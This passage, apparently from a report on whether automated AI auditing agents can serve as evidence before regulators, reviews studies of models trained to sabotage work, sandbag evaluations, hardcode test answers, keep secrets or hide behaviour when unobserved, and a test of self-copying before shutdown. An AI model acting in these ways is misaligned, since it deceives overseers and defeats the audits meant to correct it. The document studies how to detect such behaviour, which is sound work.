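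The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the Petri transcripts, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. A tribunal would therefore need the success rate for the kind of behaviour alleged, rather than an average.

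The 35.5 percent figure is also not the chance that a given prediction is right. If every run listed ten candidates and at most one of them matched, only about 4 in 100 of the chat-only agent's candidates were the planted behaviour. Some of the others may have been real quirks that the original Llama model already had and that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

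A tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they looked for it by testing each tool's output without running an investigation. In one test, a language model read all the output at once and made ten predictions. In the other, a judge model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output would have helped an auditor who didn't know it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent.

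Agents struggled partly because they neglected their tools. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper model. They also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading the Petri summaries, agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Honesty steering was worse, because steered models often admitted to misalignment that they didn't have. On the easiest targets, the agent did 11 points worse with steering. A tribunal that hears of a confession under steering should therefore ask whether a model without the hidden behaviour would also have confessed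 under the same steering.

Finally, agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Its feature list included a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

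Someone who knows the answer can easily see that a feature label pointed to it. The judge model had that advantage, and so would a tribunal that read the allegation before the feature list.

When the agent did follow up its evidence, the gain could be large. On a document-trained model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the list of sparse autoencoder features that hinted at the topic. Chance would seldom produce a difference that big, but the example is weakened because this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, including the filter on the feature list. Other tools also worked better than the feature list on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either prefilling or text completion, when it had the helper model for them.

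### Saboteurs and sandbaggers

Treutlein and colleagues ran a test that is closer to what a compliance body would do, because two of the five models in it were benign. They trained the other three, all variants of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these three models to hide the sabotage.

Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the two benign models.

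The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its summary report and average scores did not stand out from those for the benign models, although it had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. That evidence got lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained some unrelated misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A tribunal that received only the agent's summary would have missed it, which is a good reason to demand the transcripts as well.

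The saboteurs acted openly and sometimes stated their aims in their reasoning, which made the test easier. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and this made it harder. One of them gave a plainly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the comparison had been with a normal released model.

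Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, seems to be harder to catch. It matters a great deal to a compliance body because a model could use it to appear less dangerous than it is. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an auditing game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with ten detection methods. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with only black-box access.

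Looking inside the models helped somewhat. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an account of the game on the Alignment Forum, reports that features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the sandbaggers. It adds that the search was quick and perhaps too open to personal interpretation. User sampling didn't expose the sandbaggers, probably because they had no strong idea of themselves as sandbaggers, which left little for it to reveal.

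The auditors also tried training the models to bring out any ability they were holding back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. They still recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging.

### Stronger examiners in 2026

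Much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 could run an examiner agent today. Many of Haiku's failures in AuditBench were errors of judgement, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the tool-to-agent gap may narrow as agents improve. The AuditBench figures could therefore understate what a current examiner would find, but they could also overstate it, because a current target would be more capable than Llama 3.3 70B and might hide its behaviour better.

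Developers already run larger audits on their own new models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026 in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, Anthropic ran 2,300 investigation sessions on each model it tested, using about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model investigated the target, and another scored the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator could do most of what the AuditBench agent could do with its black-box tools, and could also have the target use real computer tools in an isolated environment.

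An audit like this describes the target but doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows what there was to find. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, includes one figure that comes closer to measuring it. In a test of secret-keeping, Mythos Preview had kept its secret in only about 15 percent of cases after 100 turns with an investigator. Persistent questioning evidently works well on secrets that a model can put into words. It may work less well on a slant in the model's advice, which the model might be unable to describe.

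The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, doubts that Mythos Preview could have disguised a severe problem across so many different tests. But he also thinks a model could pass all of them using fairly simple strategies if it happened to learn those in training, and he thinks Anthropic's test on a deliberately misaligned model confirms this.

That possibility matters because developers use clean audits as evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on an alignment assessment that found no dangerous, coherent goals. The *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, says the assessment included simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. A developer could make the same argument to a regulator. Its strength would depend on how often the assessment catches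 such goals when they exist, and the test with the overt saboteurs measured this only for models that don't hide them.

Even a score of zero can be misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which an automated auditor gave models tasks with an optional opportunity to weaken a control over themselves. One scenario tested whether a model would copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, which on its own would suggest restraint, but the transcripts showed that they had never considered copying themselves, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

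### What happened with clean models

The published tests contain very little evidence of how examiners perform on clean models, which is the developer's main concern in the State A case.

| Test | Clean models | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game, with human teams or Anthropic's investigator | None | None |
| Anthropic's evaluation agent | Yes, for comparison | One 88% success rate that doesn't separate false alarms from misses |
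| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | None among the ten planted behaviours | No rate in Anthropic's summary |
| AuditBench | None | None |
| Overt saboteurs | Two | Neither flagged |
| Sandbagging game | Yes | Training sometimes raised benign models' scores |

Of the tests here, only the saboteur test has a count of clean models that the examiner cleared, which is two. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear two in a row a quarter of the time. Bowman and the agent also produced that result together.

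Testing the AuditBench agent on models with no planted behaviour would be a poor way to measure false alarms, because its instructions say that the researchers have planted one and urge it to keep searching even when it feels certain. The instructions do include some good practices, such as requiring the agent to support each candidate behaviour with quotations from the target and with similar prompts that did not trigger it. But an agent that has been told a behaviour exists will probably report one even when there is none.

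In an appendix to the AuditBench paper, Sheshadri and colleagues describe using a language model to scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours that the agents had reported besides the planted ones. One of these was real. In about a fifth of the transcripts, some targets finished their answers and then wrote the user's reply as well. The researchers traced this to a fault in their own training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. They couldn't reliably reproduce any of the other unplanned behaviours in about 17,000 further samples. Those weren't formal findings, but they show how easily a long investigation can turn up apparent behaviours that can't be reproduced.

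Kane and colleagues trained five models with hidden behaviours that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and five matching clean models. They tried ten common black-box attacks on both sets, half based on prefilling and half on getting the model to speak as somebody other than an assistant. A judge model found signs of the hidden behaviour about as often in the clean models as in the others. A regulator that ran the attacks only on the disputed model might have thought it had a strong case.

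Their own method did separate the two groups. They train the target briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of its adjustable weights to change, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will need less change to show it openly. The measure is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a fraction p of those weights, and e(1) is the same after training with all of them. With p at 5 percent, each of the five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its clean counterpart. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5 percent, R was 0.64 for the false claims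 and 0 for the other two behaviours.

This method would suit a regulator with a specific allegation, such as that a model favours State A. The regulator would not have an otherwise identical model known to lack the slant, but it could train one copy of the disputed model on answers that favour State A and another on answers that favour State B. If the model learned to favour State A much more easily, the regulator could ask the developer to explain why, although the cause might be ordinary differences in the training data about the two states. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

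Simpler detectors already have measured detection and false-alarm rates, which examiner agents lack. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations. One probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs in which an AI agent had falsified something, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. These figures need careful reading, because the false alarms are counted per turn and the detections per run. If the errors were independent, a probe that wrongly flags 2 percent of neutral turns would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of honest 20-turn runs.

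## How often are labels and explanations of internals wrong?

Feature labels cannot be checked against an answer key, as the results of a planted-behaviour test can. If the examiner agent labels a feature of the disputed model "interests of State A", neither party can look up what the feature stands for, because it emerged in training and nobody defined it.

Several labels can also fit the same evidence. Suppose the feature is active on reports of State A's trade talks, speeches by its ministers and travel advice for its capital. "Interests of State A" fits these texts, but so do "State A" and "official statements on foreign affairs". To find out which label is best, the agent has to think of testing new texts, such as an essay by a dissident from State A or a press release from State B. The choice matters to the developer because only "interests of State A" suggests a bias.

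Labels written in English can be vague, which makes errors harder to identify. More than 30 percent of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons of GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Others pair a broad concept with a narrow one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it is unclear whether the neuron should also respond to question marks. A party could rely on the narrow meaning of such a label but defend it using the broad one. Someone has to decide what each label predicts before anyone can measure how often labels are wrong.

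### High-scoring labels that failed

The same 2023 paper reports a test of 300 of GPT-4's labels, drawn at random from the top 0.6 percent, all of which had scored at least 0.8 when a language model used them to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64 percent of the words that fitted its label, and the label fitted only 50 percent of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not to "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries.

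These labels had looked excellent because of the way the score samples text. It used ten passages per neuron, five of them chosen for high activity and five at random. Take a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can expose the mistake only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a fraction n of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

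1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

or about 0.5 percent when one passage in a thousand does. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of the years it names. Even among the 300 top labels, a higher score did not go with greater accuracy.

The labels did worse in causal tests. One test used prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". If the neurons labeled as responding to locations carry the name of the country, then copying their values from a run about France should make the model answer "Paris". The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs and expressions of time. On most of them, the neurons selected using GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons selected by a simple correlation with the relevant words had a much larger effect, which shows that the model contained relevant neurons that were mostly not found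 using the labels.

This evidence is old, and it concerns single neurons in a small model. Today's language models may well write better labels, and features may be easier to label than neurons. The weakness of the score is the more lasting problem, because an examiner agent will often have no other way to judge which labels to trust.

### Good labels in an untrained network

One way to test a method is to run it where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested feature labels this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights in place of the trained ones. They then fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained and random models and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

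Each label was scored by marking words in sample texts and asking a language model to judge, from the label alone, whether the marked words activate the feature. In the largest model, labels from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any country or company, scored about as well on this standard test as labels from the trained network.

The test does reject some labels. In another control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word looked the same twice, and the labels scored near chance. A likely explanation for the good scores is the structure of text itself. Most words are rare, and even a random network treats the same word consistently, so a feature can pick that word out. Small simulations gave this explanation some support, but Heap and colleagues left the cause open.

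The autoencoders' features did differ between trained and random networks. In the random networks, most features at every depth responded to one word or very few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. All the Pythia models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot, so these results don't show how a disputed model would compare with its random copy.

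A regulator with access to the weights could test a "State A" label by replacing the weights in a copy of the model with random numbers, repeating the labelling, and checking whether a "State A" feature appeared with a similar score. If one did, the score would be no evidence that the real model had learned anything about the state, let alone favoured it.

### Human raters

People, rather than a language model, could mark which texts or images fit a label, but their marks are of little use if they see the wrong examples. Most human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which favours labels that are too broad. For example, the label "animal" fits every picture that activates a neuron for lizards, and the raters never see the dogs and horses that leave the neuron inactive.

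*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two tests of scoring methods. Both alter a record of which inputs contain the concept. The Missing Labels Test deletes some correct entries, and the Extra Labels Test adds some false ones. A sound method should then give a lower score, but many common methods don't. These include methods that use only the strongest inputs and methods that mix the strongest inputs with random ones. GPT-4's labels got their 0.8 from the mixed method.

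The correlation between a neuron's activity and the concept's presence across all inputs passes both checks. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it to compare five ways of labelling neurons in two image-recognition models. They cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings more efficiently. Raters looked at 90 images for each of 1,000 neuron-label pairs.

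The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect fit. MAIA, the agent that can edit pictures to test hypotheses, averaged only 0.12. The best result came from a much simpler method that picks labels from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus on a neuron's strongest responses and so produce labels too specific for its weaker ones.

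Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a label that names one of them can be true and still leave out most of the neuron's activity. A correlation of 0.12 therefore does not mean that 88 percent of the labels were wrong. Mistakes by the raters also lower the figures. In a pilot with clear concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 100 of 50,000 images contained a lizard, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected for this, partly by using another AI model's guess about each image. The same labelling method also came first when they combined the ratings without those guesses.

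The lizard problem would be severe in the State A case, since very few passages in ordinary text concern the interests of any one state. The human or machine marking the passages would need a very low error rate, or false marks would outnumber correct ones.

### Six circuits that experts had already explained

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with those of human researchers. The agent studied six circuits from earlier papers, each with between 8 and 64 components. The human researchers had sorted each circuit's components into groups and described what each group does. GPT-5, acting as the judge model, read the agent's explanation of a component and picked the human description that it matched. The agent usually fell short of full agreement with the experts, but both it and the one-pass version, which can't run its own experiments, looked competitive with them.

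Some of that agreement was easy to get. For a circuit that compares years, the human researchers used only two descriptions, one for all eight attention heads and one for all four blocks of neurons. An agent could match the human description of most components just by knowing whether each was an attention head or a block of neurons.

The published labels used as an answer key also contain mistakes. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples from a large collection of text. The head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 percent of them. A judge model that treats the published label as correct would give the agent a lower score for this finding. The label may still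 hold for the narrow set of sentences that the earlier researchers studied, but then it should have included that limit.

Another circuit tracks which object is in which box. The published account describes 40 of its attention heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object at least half of the time, and one did so in 2 percent of cases. A description can fit a group as a whole but be wrong about many of its members, which matters whenever an examiner's report describes a group of features with a single phrase.

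### Memory, guesswork and scrambled evidence

An agent's agreement with a published answer is weak evidence of skill if the agent already knows that answer. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could recite the name-completion circuit from memory. GPT-5, which graded the agent's answer against the published circuit, also had some memory of it.

Nobody would have noticed this from the agent's work, because the agent never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and made mistakes. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for objects in boxes, it said it did not know the circuit, then described a mechanism much like the published one. It seems to have worked out what such a circuit would have to do.

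A capable agent could produce a plausible story about a secret loyalty just from what it has read about how models misbehave, even though there is no published account of the disputed model for it to recite. The developer would want to know how much the agent's explanation depended on the experimental results.

Haklay and colleagues tried to measure this by corrupting the results before the agent saw them. For each experiment they shuffled the real numbers, then gave the agent a blend:

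reading = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the true numbers, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. The test covered α = 0 and six values from 0.5 to 1. The agent's accuracy hardly fell up to α = 0.7 but dropped substantially above that, and the one-pass version followed the same pattern.

At α = 0.7, every reading was a blend of 30 percent true value and 70 percent shuffled value, rather than 70 percent of the readings being false and the rest intact. Suppose a head puts 0.81 of its attention on the right name and 0.02 on an unrelated word, and the shuffle exchanges the two. The agent then sees about 0.26 on the name and 0.57 on the other word, so a single sentence would be misleading. If the shuffle picks a different word in each sentence, though, the right name still stands out across ten sentences, because it is the only word that gets a sizable share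 of attention in all of them.

The agent's results held steady up to α = 0.7. It may have recovered the pattern from noisy data, as a good analyst would, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. The drop above 0.7 suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation, because the shuffling didn't change the sentences, and an agent relying only on memory could have kept giving the same answers at α = 1. Either explanation remains possible for the lower values.

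A sharper test would give the agent coherent but false evidence, such as the complete results from a different head. An agent that follows the evidence should then describe that other head's function. A tribunal could ask for the same test with a disputed model, giving the agent results from a model without the alleged slant to see whether it still reports a loyalty to State A.

### Swapping components

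Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing the weights of one with those of the other should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swap two parts of a head separately. The KQ part determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV part determines what information it passes on. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

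dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where each JSD, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap moves the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

These distances give a score for the agent's groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

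s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head's score approaches 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to the others, and falls below zero if it would fit better in another group. The score for the grouping is the average over all heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-pass version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
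| Completing a name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups always scored higher than random ones, but their scores were near or below zero. Even the experts' groups scored no higher than 0.21. The agent's results varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping for the acronym circuit reached 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, but in the Pythia circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

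A regulator could use the swap test to choose between several runs of an agent, but not to find out whether the labels are right. The test checks only which heads belong together, so if the agent exchanged the descriptions of two groups, every score in the table would stay the same. The test may also place two heads close together simply because neither has much influence on the predictions.

### When the agent runs the whole investigation

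An examiner's finding about a disputed model would depend on many labels and experiments, and on the agent's judgement about which to pursue. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results as they would a conference submission. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to rented computers for its experiments.

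The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Their initial ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of their model credits unspent.

Concluding from a few failed tests that a model contains nothing relevant would be an especially serious mistake in a compliance case. In the second paper, the agent looked inside a model for signs that its input data had changed in kind. It tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". An examiner agent could make the same mistake by testing a few features and reporting that a model has no hidden loyalty.

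An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had warned it that six hand-made measures could not establish such a conclusion. Both agents tended to answer criticism by adding caveats to their papers instead of running the better experiments they needed. They also gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer and cited its approval in their final reports. A tribunal should be careful with an examiner's report that mentions favourable AI reviews, and should ask for the unfavourable ones too.

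Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents dropped attractive claims that failed their tests, and they supplied a script to reproduce every figure.

Two papers are a small sample, and neither was about labelling features. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, both of which may have made them harsher. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so they were probably not specific to one model or its software. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

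### Which statements a party can check

The statements in an examiner's report that are easiest to check are those about causal effects. A developer can try to reproduce the figures in a statement such as "Suppressing this feature cuts the share of slanted answers from 31 to 8 percent." Those figures hold only for the questions and suppression strength the agent used, so the report has to specify both.

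Statements about when a feature is active can also be tested. The regulator might claim that the feature is active on 90 percent of passages about State A's interests and on 3 percent of passages about State B's. The developer could then test that claim on its own passages about both states, including some that mention State A but not its interests. The parties would need to agree in advance on which passages count as being about a state's interests, because a vague label lets either side explain away a bad result.

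No existing test can establish that a feature "represents the interests of State A". Even if suppressing the feature removed the slant, the feature might represent deference to officials or formal diplomatic language. The agent can make the label more credible by testing these alternatives and rejecting those that fail, but it can't show that it has considered every alternative.

The regulator can avoid much of this dispute by numbering the feature instead of naming it, and reporting only what activates it and what changes when the agent suppresses it. If the evidence of favouritism is still strong without the name, the developer gains little by attacking the label.

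## What would a valid error rate look like?

An examiner's conclusion may be false even if the developer can reproduce every figure in the report, so a tribunal needs to know how often findings of this kind are wrong. That depends on the agent's sensitivity, which planted-behaviour tests estimate, and on its false-positive rate, the share of models without the behaviour that it reports as having it.

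### From a finding to a probability

Suppose the tribunal thinks, before it hears about the agent, there is a 10 percent chance that the disputed model favours State A. Suppose also that the agent has a sensitivity of 58 percent, borrowed from the best average score in AuditBench, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which is a guess.

Of 1,000 models in the same position, about 100 would favour State A, and the agent would accuse 58 of them. It would also wrongly accuse 45 of the other 900. Of the 103 accusations, 58 would be correct, so an accusation raises the probability that a model favours State A from 10 to 56 percent.

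In general, if p is the probability before the finding, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

P(true, given the finding) = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

The same rule is simpler in odds:

odds after the finding = odds before it × s/f

The likelihood ratio, s/f, is how many times more probable the finding is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Here it is 58/5 = 11.6, so the odds that the allegation is true rise from 1:9 to 11.6:9.

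| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | False accusations per 900 clean models | Probability after a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 9 | 87% |
| 5% | 11.6 | 45 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 180 | 24% |

In this example, false alarms matter more than misses. If the agent caught every guilty model and its false-positive rate stayed at 5 percent, the probability that a flagged model is guilty would rise only from 56 to 69 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent instead would raise it to 87 percent. A tribunal that decides on the balance of probabilities would need a false-positive rate below 6.4 percent to rely on the finding alone. To be 95 percent sure, it would need a rate of about 0.34 percent or lower.

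The formula also applies when the agent finds nothing. With the same rates, a clean report lowers the probability from 10 percent to just under 5 percent, which helps the developer but falls well short of clearing it.

The starting probability of 10 percent has to come from evidence other than the agent's report, such as complaints from diplomats, and people will disagree about it. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a tribunal that started at 1 percent would end at about 10 percent, and one that started at 50 percent would end at 92 percent. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) discussed this difficulty in its 2016 report on forensic science, which gives an equivalent formula. PCAST noted that some commentators would rather give jurors the measured rates and let them do the weighing.

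How the allegation arose also matters. If the agent tested a clean model for loyalty to each of 50 states, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each test, it would report two or three loyalties on average. A regulator that then brought a case about one of them without mentioning the other 49 tests would give the tribunal a very misleading error rate.

### Ten guesses and one accusation

The 58 percent in this example is a stand-in, because AuditBench gave the agent up to ten guesses and did not measure its sensitivity for one specific accusation.

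Suppose an agent skipped the investigation and always named the same ten of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. It would succeed on 71 percent of the models. It would also accuse every clean model of all ten, so the likelihood ratio for each of those ten would be 1, and its accusations would be worthless as evidence. The real agent had to work out the behaviours without a list. But Sheshadri and colleagues have since published the list of 14, along with the name that all 56 models answer to, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and a newer examiner agent may have been trained on both.

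A regulator could define a finding as "loyalty to State A is among the ten candidates". The false-positive rate would then be the share of clean models for which the agent lists that loyalty, and it could be high if the agent has to name ten candidates. Or the regulator could count only the agent's top candidate, but this would lower the sensitivity. If the right answer were equally likely to be in any of the ten places, the 58 percent would fall to 5.8 percent. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a finding would then raise the tribunal's estimate of the probability that the model is loyal to State A from 10 percent to only about 11 percent. A good agent would presumably rank its candidates better than that, but AuditBench's score doesn't take the ranking into account.

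An agent that starts from a specific allegation might also do better than 58 percent, because it has only one question to answer. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the allegation, letting it answer "yes", "no" or "inconclusive", and running it on models with and without the alleged behaviour.

The false-positive rate should be calculated only from definite answers, because a regulator would only bring a case on a definite answer. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that is inconclusive in 990 tests out of 1,000 and wrong in the other ten. Its false-positive rate might look like 1 percent if the inconclusive tests were counted, but every definite answer it gave was false.

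Both rates also depend on how strong the accusation is. Treutlein and colleagues graded the answers of their saboteurs and benign models against two standards. When the grader looked for any flaw that might be subtle sabotage, it flagged some of the benign models' answers too. Looking only for unmistakable sabotage, it never flagged the benign models, but it flagged the saboteurs only some of the time. "Slightly favours State A" and "secretly works for State A" would also have different error rates, so a regulator can't argue one using the rate measured for the other.

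### What a small test can prove

Suppose an examiner clears every clean model in a test. If its real false-positive rate is f, the chance of this happening with n independent models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any false alarm rate above the bound would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95 percent of the time. The last column below shows how far a finding would move a tribunal from an initial estimate of 10 percent, with the true rate at the bound and a sensitivity of 58 percent.

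| Clean models, no false alarms | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate | Probability after a finding, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 20% |
| 25 | 11% | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 57% |
| 100 | 3% | 69% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 87% |

The first row is based on the test with the overt saboteurs, in which the examiner cleared two benign models. Given that result, the false-positive rate could still be so high that a finding would make the allegation slightly less likely. The examiner also identified all three saboteurs in that test, but this shows only that its sensitivity is probably above 37 percent.

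PCAST says that a reliable method's false-positive rate should "certainly be less than 5 percent", and that experts should tell the jury the upper bound rather than the observed rate. To meet that standard, an examiner agent must be tested on at least 59 clean models and raise no false alarms. If it raises one, the minimum is 93 models. Test sets of this size are plausible, given that Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models for AuditBench.

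The models have to be independent. If a laboratory makes 59 clean models by lightly retraining the same open model, and the original has some harmless quirk that fools the agent, the agent may fail on all of them or on none. Running the agent 59 times on one clean model is worse, because it measures the false-positive rate only for that model.

Large numbers of runs can look more impressive than they are for the same reason. Each AuditBench configuration had 896 runs, but those runs covered 14 behaviours, with 64 runs for each. A standard correction for results that come in groups is

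effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of runs, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.3, which is only an illustration, the 896 runs would be worth about 45 independent ones.

The clean models in the test also have to include some that are hard to clear. A model trained on little text about State A is easy to clear. The developer would want the test to include models trained on a lot of text about State A, models that defer to any official, and models that favour State B, because each of these traits is an innocent explanation in its own case.

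A single false-positive rate can also hide differences between kinds of clean model. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer. It raised 12 false alarms on 48 clean models, a rate of 25 percent with an upper bound of about 37 percent. The detector was more reliable on models that sort inputs into many classes than on models with few, so the overall rate would mislead a tribunal that didn't know which kind was in dispute.

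### Valid in general and valid in this case

PCAST's 2016 report was about methods such as fingerprint and bullet comparison, which courts had accepted for decades without much testing. It separates two requirements that correspond to the last two conditions of Rule 702. Foundational validity means that the method can be reliable in principle, as shown by measurements of its sensitivity and false-positive rate. Validity as applied means that the examiner could apply the method reliably and did so in the case at hand.

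PCAST considers a method foundationally valid only if it follows a consistent procedure and separate groups have tested it in several studies, using samples like those in real cases. The examiners in those studies must not know the right answers. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance and share their data, and whoever runs or oversees a study must have no stake in the result.

PCAST is stricter with subjective methods, in which the examiner uses a lot of judgement. Nobody can check the steps one by one, so the only way to validate the method is to give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes. An examiner agent belongs in this category even though it is software, because it decides what to look at and when the evidence is strong enough. It isn't obvious what would count as "many examiners" here, since a thousand runs of one agent are more like one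 examiner working a thousand times than a thousand examiners.

The report's verdicts show how demanding these criteria are. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one properly designed study, although that study found an error rate of about 1 in 66. Fingerprint analysis passed because it had two such studies. The upper bounds on its false-positive rate were 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the other, so even a method that passes can have a very uncertain error rate.

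A clean record in real cases doesn't establish an error rate. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. As PCAST points out, he was assuming that every mistake had been discovered. A company that advertised that its examiner agent had made no known errors in 500 audits would be making the same assumption.

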